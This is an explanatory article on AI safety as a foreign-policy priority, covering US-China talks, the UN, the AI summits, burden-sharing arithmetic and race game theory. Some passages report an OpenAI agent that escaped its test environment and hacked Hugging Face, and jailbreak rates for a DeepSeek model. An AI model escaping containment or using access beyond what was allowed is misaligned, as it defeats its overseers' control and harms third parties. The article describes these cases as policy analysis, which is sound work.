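# AI safety as a foreign policy priority: the case for it and the diplomatic tools

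## What AI safety means in foreign policy

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It began as a research subject and later became a concern of the companies that build AI. Since 2023 governments have also discussed it at a series of international summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between the United States and China, because an AI system built in one country can harm people in another and no single government has authority over every company that builds such systems. Some officials and scholars argue that AI safety deserves the same sustained diplomatic effort as war, trade and nuclear weapons.

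### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

The diplomacy is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising research or operating a computer, whereas a chess program can only play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments requested at the first AI summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, and most of those at the frontier are American or Chinese. Because newer models keep replacing the most capable ones, an agreement that named particular models would soon be out of date.

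Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that two risks from AI models, misuse and loss of control, were grave enough for its attention (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*).

Misuse means people using AI to do harm. Anthropic disclosed that a Russia-linked espionage group had used its Claude models in a hacking campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The hackers compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers and altered the records that steer internet traffic, sending travellers' connections to servers the hackers controlled, as Martin reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Martin also notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering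 misuse of AI* (2026) describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not as typical. Only one of them, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved the company's most powerful class of models, so the spies found Claude useful without using that class.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of their developers or users in ways that people cannot readily stop. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, escaped its closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues use the term more strictly, for systems outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause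 this. The July break-in fits the broader definition but not theirs, since the episode ended and OpenAI could investigate it.

The distinction matters to diplomats because governments also misuse AI. A state that runs hacking campaigns has little wish to discuss them with its targets, but an AI system that escapes its developer is in no country's interest. According to an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as threats that Washington and Beijing needed to discuss, a list that does not include hacking by governments.

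### What makes an issue a priority

GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) refers to a May 2023 statement in which a group of scientists and public figures declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing such a statement requires no further action. An issue becomes a foreign policy priority when heads of government spend time on it, a ministry is responsible for it, it has staff and money, and governments will give up something else they want to make progress on it.

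Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons meet this description. They have a treaty and a standing organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and whose board of governors can follow a single case for many years. At the board's September 2026 meeting, the United Kingdom welcomed Syria's cooperation on questions that had been open for fifteen years (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). Leaders also raise the subject in person. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, which was mostly about trade, Donald Trump's and Xi Jinping's governments restated that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. The United States and European countries have also given up oil purchases and other trade with Iran to press for limits on its nuclear programme.

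Climate change is a less encouraging comparison. It too has treaties, a yearly conference and speeches by foreign ministers, but governments have often declined to bear the costs of acting on it. An issue can therefore hold leaders' attention for decades and still lose out to competing goals.

By these standards AI safety is a partial priority. Leaders now spend time on it. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results. But it was one item among many, alongside tariffs, farm goods and chips.

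Responsibility for AI safety in foreign policy is spread across departments in both Britain and the United States. When the House of Lords debated global AI governance in June 2026, a junior minister from the science department replied, not one from the Foreign Office (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October the AI minister was speaking for the Cabinet Office and the business department (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). In the United States, the Treasury Secretary announced the opening of AI talks with China, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set out the American position at the Security Council.

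Money and staff have gone mainly into technical work. In 2023 the UK government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the state. Such institutes give diplomats topics to discuss, but their testing budgets do not fund negotiators.

The case is weakest on willingness to trade other goals for safety, at least in Washington. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead has no reason to open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States and China had just agreed to set up a way of communicating about AI incidents, which required little sacrifice from either.

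Priorities also fade. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the statement on AI from the 2025 summit of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, did not contain the word "safety". Ministers change as well. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then British Foreign Secretary, predicted that AI would become the defining foreign policy challenge within two years (GMX, *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*). By September she had left the post. Her successor, Ed Miliband, took up the theme, telling the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the heart of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two days earlier he had spoken about climate security at New York Climate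 Week.

### Talks, statements and treaties

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between government representatives acting in that role. Only these talks can commit a government, so participants tend to keep to their instructions. In unofficial talks, or Track 2, scientists, company staff and former officials can try out ideas that no ministry has approved, and their governments can disown the result. In Track 1.5 talks, which fall between the two, serving officials attend in a private capacity.

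Official and unofficial dialogues influence each other, often slowly. Washington and Beijing opened an official dialogue in September 2026. Zhao expects it to begin with incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors. He thinks it could later cover AI in critical infrastructure and high-risk military settings. Experts have discussed these subjects, but the two governments have not adopted joint positions on them.

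The outcomes of official talks vary considerably in force. A statement records what governments say they believe or intend. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, but it does not oblige any government to act on them. It is useful because later negotiators can start from its agreed wording.

A confidence-building measure is a modest practical step that lets rivals see what each other is doing, such as advance notice, an exchange of information or an emergency hotline. One example is the mechanism the United States proposed to China in September 2026 for notifying each other of certain AI-related security incidents. Such a measure does not change either side's AI programme, and aims only to reduce the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack.

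A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, but it does not necessarily provide for verification, meaning ways of checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Negotiators have to settle that separately. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons comes with inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A demand for a treaty is only a statement and does not amount to progress towards one. For example, CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used a Security Council debate in September 2025 to renew his call for a binding ban, by 2026, on autonomous weapons that kill without human control.

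### Who matters

The United States and China matter most, because their companies build most frontier models and their governments have the most direct authority over those companies. They disagree about international institutions. Kratsios opposed a global regulator at the Security Council and wanted international cooperation to centre on sharing best practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xi has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

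Companies cannot sign treaties, but they matter to AI diplomacy because they hold the models, usually learn first when something goes wrong, and decide which outsiders may test a system before release. Their leaders also disagree with one another. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the biggest risk was the concentration of powerful AI among a few companies and countries, and he warned against narratives built on fear. Delangue's view suits his company, whose business depends on distributing AI models openly, just as strict testing may suit a firm that can afford it.

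Middle powers are states with diplomatic weight but no company at the AI frontier, such as Canada, South Korea or the United Kingdom. They can offer expertise and a place to meet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. This access gives the UK influence, but it depends on an American company's consent. Middle powers also want AI for themselves. In an April 2026 speech at RUSI, a London defence think tank, the British science secretary Liz Kendall urged closer work with other middle powers and called AI the engine of economic and hard power.

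International bodies provide meeting places and shared evidence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to a United Nations transcript of Guterres's remarks. Neither can compel a company to do anything. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

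### Two neighbouring subjects

Diplomats also use AI, for instance to draft, translate or analyse. *The Foreign Policy AI Governance Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats AI in statecraft as a high-stakes use that standard tests assess poorly. Whether a foreign ministry can trust its own tools is a separate question from AI safety as a subject of diplomacy, which would remain even if diplomats didn't use AI.

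Foreign policy on AI safety also overlaps with domestic regulation. A domestic law binds companies that operate in one country, while a diplomatic agreement binds or persuades other governments. Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They may not cover a Chinese company that only publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, and people abroad can run the copies. Domestic rules therefore leave a gap abroad that only other governments, or agreements with them, can fill. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or services abroad, are national laws with a foreign policy purpose. The ones relevant here mostly cover advanced AI chips.

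### Chronology

- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their governments' first dedicated talks on AI, in Geneva.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit, in Seoul.
- July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI capacity-building.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
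- January 2025: Experts publish the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- June 2025: G7 leaders issue a statement on AI and prosperity that omits the word "safety".
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI.
- September 2025: The UN Security Council holds a high-level debate on AI.
- November 2025: Xi promotes a world AI organisation at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea.
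- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- July 2026: The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agent broke into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to open an official AI dialogue.
- 23 September 2026: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face brief the UN Security Council.
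- 26 September 2026: Washington and Beijing announce a channel for AI incidents after Xi's state visit.
- 16 November 2026: The United States restricts remote access to advanced AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

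## The case for making AI safety a foreign policy priority

Advocates of making AI safety a foreign policy priority usually rely on four claims: harm from frontier AI crosses borders; few governments have authority over the companies that build it; those governments have reason to take too little care, because other countries bear much of the harm; and rules cost less before a disaster than after one. The last claim is the weakest, since it depends on a reading of history that even some supporters of global AI rules dispute.

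### Harm that crosses borders

Someone who uses an AI model to design a pathogen may live on a different continent from the people who built the model, and the outbreak may start in a third place. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that people can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. The states that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted this in principle when they described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", a phrase that GCSP quotes in arguing for cooperation.

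Weak safeguards in one country matter to others. In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) cite US government research on R1-0528, an open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard jailbreaking methods, which get round a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. The US government competes with China over AI, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests.

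The case for diplomacy concerns AI harms that can cross borders, mainly large cyberattacks, biological weapons, systems that escape control and accidents between armed forces. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, adds a market crash set off by automated trading, which could spread because AI is becoming central to the world's banks. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, does most of its damage where a company sells it, and the government there can deal with it.

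It can also be hard to know whom to blame for cross-border harm. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt the Department for Work and Pensions, but the authorities did not know who they were, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government in that position doesn't know which country, if any, to complain to. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, warns that states may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts.

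### Few governments can reach the developers

American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and Chinese firms control about 10%, according to another article in Foreign Affairs. Compute is only a rough guide to who builds frontier models, but it suggests that the main developers are in the United States and China.

A government without a frontier developer can still regulate AI services in its own market and protect its own hospitals and power grids. The European Union has gone furthest with regulation, and many people expected other countries to copy its AI rules, as they had copied earlier European standards. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), finds that this has not yet happened. Rules for products on sale also don't cover what happens inside a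 company before release. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, and no foreign regulator had any say over that test.

For most states, diplomacy is the main way to influence how companies develop frontier AI, but it works only if the other side responds. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

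### Why a developer state takes too little care

A simple example shows why governments that host developers might not respond. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that a precaution, such as several months of extra testing before release, costs the developer state 30 and cuts the expected harm to the world (the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability) by 60. The world as a whole would gain 30, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer state bears only a quarter of the harm, so the precaution would cost it 30 and save it only 15. It declines, even though other countries would have gained 45.

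They could change the outcome by covering the shortfall. Any payment between 15 and 45 leaves both sides better off than if nothing happens. The table uses a payment of 20.

| | Developer state | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precaution, no payment | −15 | +45 | +30 |
| Precaution, others pay 20 | +5 | +25 | +30 |

The compensation would rarely be cash, but it could be investment, market access, technical help or a concession in an unrelated negotiation. Arranging it is the difficult part. If nine countries share the gain of 45 equally, each gains 5, so none will cover a shortfall of 15 alone, and each would prefer that the other eight cover it.

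Adding a second developer state helps only enough for both to break even. Suppose each bears a quarter of the world's harm and both take the same precaution. Each saves 15 from its own precaution and 15 from its rival's, which only covers the 30 it pays, while the remaining countries gain 60 without paying anything. Even if Washington and Beijing fully honoured a bargain, neither would be better off unless others contributed or the two bore a larger share of the harm. Each would also be tempted to let the other pay, which is one reason rivalry makes cooperation hard.

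The argument depends on the size of that share, which nobody has measured. The United States has a very large economy and many targets for hackers, so its share could be well above a quarter. With these numbers, a state that bore more than half the harm would take the precaution without any diplomacy. At a quarter share, the argument for diplomacy applies to precautions that cost between 15 and 60. The developer state would pay for anything cheaper on its own, and nobody should want anything more expensive.

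### Cooper and the Hiroshima comparison

The best-known argument for acting before a disaster came in July 2026 from Yvette Cooper, then British Foreign Secretary. In *Britain's place in the new world order*, an essay for Chatham House's magazine, Cooper (2026) described a gathering storm of geopolitical instability, economic coercion, technological change and climate damage, and wrote that AI could become the greatest security challenge of the next decade. She told the Guardian that she wanted the United States and China at the table, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

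Cooper's main argument was that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after the world had seen its power at Hiroshima, and "we cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent". Bernama's *Uk's Cooper* quotes her as seeing "clear parallels" with the consensus that Britain helped to build after the Second World War, which allowed nuclear power to develop while containing nuclear weapons. She pointed out that the big powers have no such agreements on AI. That month a UN panel also warned that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk might lead to catastrophe, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away.

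The Next Web also noted that Cooper's essay appeared while Labour politicians were positioning themselves for a likely Burnham government, and a sweeping essay on foreign policy is one way to show ambition. Burnham took office that month and made Cooper Health Secretary, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). He has kept her focus on AI by making control of it the main goal of Britain's G20 year.

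The comparison with nuclear technology is partly sound. Both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses. The post-war bargain let countries build reactors while limiting the spread of bombs, and Cooper wants roughly that kind of deal for AI. Bitter enemies also came to see that some outcomes would be terrible for both sides.

An AI system that escapes its developer would look more like the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station than the bombing of Hiroshima, which was a deliberate act of war by a government. Wilkinson and colleagues use the Chernobyl case and note that it pushed governments into binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked.

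Nuclear diplomacy also had the help of fear of retaliation, which AI diplomacy lacks. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, one speaker observed that atomic bombs were used only when the United States alone had them. Once other countries had them, the consequences of using them were too severe. That fear does nothing to restrain an escaped AI agent, and little to restrain criminals whom nobody can identify.

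Fear of retaliation also gave diplomats time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, so even a catastrophe did not bring quick agreement. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, whereas Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

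An AI disaster might also be hard to recognise. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, it could happen through a long run of serious cyberattacks, none of them decisive. Britain may be seeing the start of this. Burnham said that more AI-assisted attacks came to light in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

The more awkward problem for Cooper is that governments waited in her own example. Wilkinson and colleagues think this is the normal pattern. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led governments to strengthen their cyber authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that experts had long understood the risks before Chernobyl and the financial crisis, but governments acted only after things had gone wrong, and they expect governments to do the same with AI.

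GCSP is more hopeful. It points out that states have agreed a UN convention on cybercrime and an ocean conservation treaty in the past two years, even though relations between the great powers were poor. But neither agreement requires a great power to restrain an industry that it relies on for economic and military advantage.

Rules set early can probably prevent harm that later rules could only respond to, but they are also harder to agree on because nobody has yet suffered that harm. Governments tend to respond well to a crisis when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring in place, and badly when they improvise, as many did with COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, and giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

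Cold War experience supports starting talks on AI safety early. American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contact was an important reason this worked. The lack of such contact with China and Pakistan hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favour it. Governments that wait for an AI emergency before they start talking may face the same obstacle.

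### The American versions of the argument

Cooper was writing for a country that wants to bring others together, while Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser until 2025, writes about what the two AI superpowers should do. He wants sustained, senior-level diplomacy between Washington and Beijing while both keep competing for the lead, and he sees the intensity of that competition as the reason to talk. Terrorists could use AI against either country, and armed forces that rely on AI to make faster decisions could start a conflict by accident.

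He offers the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which took more than a year to negotiate, as proof that this can work. He explains that Beijing is wary of American proposals to reduce risk and that Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so agreeing to the statement meant visibly differing from Russia. A sceptic could cite the same statement as evidence that a year of negotiation achieves little.

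Sullivan is also more careful than Cooper about the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count missiles. A fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model can speed up scientific research and help to kill people. AI threats come from non-state groups and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, as well as from governments. In the United States, competing private companies lead AI development. Experts also disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will advance, while governments with nuclear weapons basically understood the technology. Sullivan concludes that governments must start at once, because the nuclear rules took years to devise and decades of work to maintain.

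Knight and Singer respond to the same difficulties with a more modest proposal. They want the United States and China to discuss how to look for dangers without sharing what they find. The two sides could compare ways of organising red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses. They could discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI help lets people make dangerous compounds faster, using harmless experiments as stand-ins. They could also discuss filters and usage limits outside the model. The talks would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

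They set these limits because, as RAND also notes, techniques that make AI safer often have other uses. Telling a rival how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to telling it how to build one. Knight and Singer also admit that such talks are only as useful as each side's expertise, and that China has less technical capacity for measuring catastrophic risks. China is catching up, though. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven risk areas and identified biological and chemical risks in most of them.

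The proposals differ in ambition, so making AI safety a "priority" can mean different things. A government could accept everything Knight and Singer propose and still refuse the international rules that Cooper had in mind.

### Uncertain risks

Critics are right that nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. In a letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee in November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

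The usual reply is that governments routinely insure against unlikely disasters. Sullivan says he prepared for the whole range of possibilities as national security adviser. In an article discussed in a PBS interview, he and a co-author set out eight scenarios for competition with China.

This reply only partly succeeds, because the probability of disaster still matters. In the invented example, if the disaster is half as likely as first assumed, the precaution saves 30 and costs 30, so it is no longer clearly worth taking. Uncertainty is therefore a poor objection to cheap measures, such as talks about testing methods, but a much better one to expensive limits on development. The evidence is also uneven. Hackers already use AI against governments, whereas the case for a catastrophic loss of control depends on forecasts.

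### Scarce attention

AI safety competes with other demands on foreign ministers' attention. Cooper's essay also dealt with war in Europe, a closed strait in the Middle East and people smuggling. Bicer (2026), in *UK's top diplomat warns of 'AI Hiroshima' and shifting world order*, reports that she called for a more European NATO and a more settled relationship with the EU. She also expected less help from the United States, which makes global rules on AI harder to negotiate and leaves British diplomats with more work elsewhere.

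Attention can shift quickly, though. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues described AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers. By the end of November Burnham had called the speed of the change "unbelievable" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This interest can fade as quickly as it arrived, which is a reason to use it to set up something lasting.

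Supporters disagree about how much of leaders' time AI safety needs. Knight and Singer want narrow technical talks, conducted largely by experts outside government, that continue whatever the state of relations between Washington and Beijing. Sullivan thinks unofficial talks are valuable but cannot replace talks between governments. The 2024 statement suggests that both sides have a point, since the commitment took a long negotiation and had to come from the two presidents.

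### Safety decided at home

One argument against making AI safety a foreign policy priority is that companies decide what to train and release, and national governments decide what companies may do, so a foreign ministry has little to add. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. Donald Trump has gone further, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

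In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, largely accepts the objection. He expects the most important decisions to come from within the two countries, and doubts that binding agreements with strong enforcement are possible now. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". In terms of the invented example, it depends on each country's own share of the harm being large enough to make that country act.

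Sheehan still wants diplomacy because each side can learn better methods from the other and find out what the other is actually doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety altogether. He doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other, but he argues that officials who talk for long enough can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. As a guide to what to share, he suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary.

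Pressure from abroad can also change domestic law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Knight and Singer recount that after an international outcry the Chinese government punished him, outlawed such editing without authorisation and set up a national ethics committee. They add that the rules match Western ones "at least on paper". The case is encouraging, but China was not giving up a technology it saw as decisive for its power.

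The objection is weakest for countries without AI developers. If Kenya or Brazil accepted it, they would have to rely on decisions made in other countries. The domestic effort is also not very large in the United States, the most important country. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

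### Whose interests safety serves

States that are behind in AI can reasonably suspect that putting safety first means staying behind. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo, and promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. This message suits China, but it also appeals to poorer countries. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many of them care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it.

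The suspicion has some historical basis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea of governing AI by restricting computing hardware, an idea that gradually came to be aimed mainly at China. It names Sullivan among the officials who embraced the policy. Sullivan writes that he worked to keep the United States ahead so that AI would "work for us rather than against us". A Chinese official reading his appeal for joint risk reduction would surely remember that.

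Western critics share some of the worry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not let it become an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

Supporters of safety diplomacy can answer that rules on frontier AI fall hardest on whoever has frontier AI, which at present means mainly American companies. That answer is convincing only if the rules bind the leading companies. It would hold for testing requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic must also meet, but not for a ban on selling chips to a competitor, even if the ban's supporters call it a safety measure.

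In the invented example, other countries gain 45 from the precaution, so they should be willing to give up at most 45 for it. If they would have to give up access to AI, which they value at 50, they will refuse, even if they fully believe the warnings about the danger.

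## Why competition over AI capability makes cooperation hard

A government that slows down its AI companies to make AI safer can't be sure that its rival will do the same. Precautions take time, staff and compute, and the United States and China both regard AI as critical to their rivalry. Whether they can cooperate anyway depends on what each would gain by getting ahead and what each believes about the other.

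### A pure race and a shared danger

Suppose that two rival states can each develop AI carefully or rush. The payoffs below are made-up numbers, and higher is better. In each cell the state's own payoff comes first and its rival's second. In a pure race, the best outcome for either state is to rush while the other is careful:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
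| State rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state always does better by rushing here. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against one that rushes. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not change the outcome, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise to be careful would still do better by rushing. Only something that changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for rushing, would help.

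Danger can change them too. If a rushed system might cause a disaster at home, the payoff from rushing alone could fall from 4 to 2.5:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| State rushes | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, being careful yields 3p + (1 − p) on average and rushing yields 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so being careful is better when p is above two thirds. At 70%, for instance, being careful yields 2.4 and rushing yields 2.35, while at 60% being careful yields 2.2 and rushing yields 2.3.

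Two governments in this position could both rush even though each would prefer that both be careful, because neither was confident enough that the other would be. Information about the rival's precautions could change their decisions, which is the basic argument for talking. But assurances alone would do little. A state that intends to rush would also promise to be careful, since it gets 2.5 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes. Each state therefore needs evidence of the other's precautions that is hard to fake.

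The two-thirds figure depends on the assumed payoffs. If falling behind is so bad that being careful alone has a payoff of 0 instead of 1, a state needs to be 80% sure that its rival will also be careful. If precautions are so small a burden that being careful alone has a payoff of 1.9, a probability of one in six is enough. Much of the American debate about slowing down is over how bad it would be to fall behind and how burdensome precautions would be.

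### The fear of losing the lead

Donald Trump sees competition over AI as close to a pure race. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the warnings about AI exaggerated (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won and that the American defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He argued against slowing down by saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

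That argument works even for someone who takes the danger seriously. In the shared-danger table, being careful alone is the worst outcome, so anyone nearly certain that China will rush should rush too. The administration also has reason to think the American lead is fragile. The Straits Times reports that open-weight Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much, despite American limits on chip sales.

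The administration does not reject safety outright. Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for faster innovation with safeguards, and that large AI companies must not capture the regulators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium but wanted technology companies to lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

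Sacks has a point about companies. The threat of a lawsuit lowers a company's payoff from rushing, much as danger does in the second table, and American courts can create that threat without diplomacy. But no court can deter two superpowers this way, and a company that slows down alone still risks losing customers to American competitors.

Others think the administration overestimates how far caution would set the United States back. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the measures safety advocates want would set the country back perhaps 1–2% in the race, while it has a tenfold advantage in compute. If that is right, the United States could take these measures alone and lose almost no ground. But the lead in compute hasn't produced a comparable lead in models. If Asia Society is right that the gap is two to three months, Washington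 has less room for caution than the compute figures suggest.

### When knowing more adds to the danger

In the shared-danger table, a state benefits from knowing how careful its rival is. Knowing how capable the rival is can have the opposite effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI, so cutting corners helps a team win. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster.

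The paper also accounts for how much a team minds losing to a rival, which it calls enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams and a maximum capability of 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
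| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, but it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. At enmity 1, these effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the winner causes a disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%.

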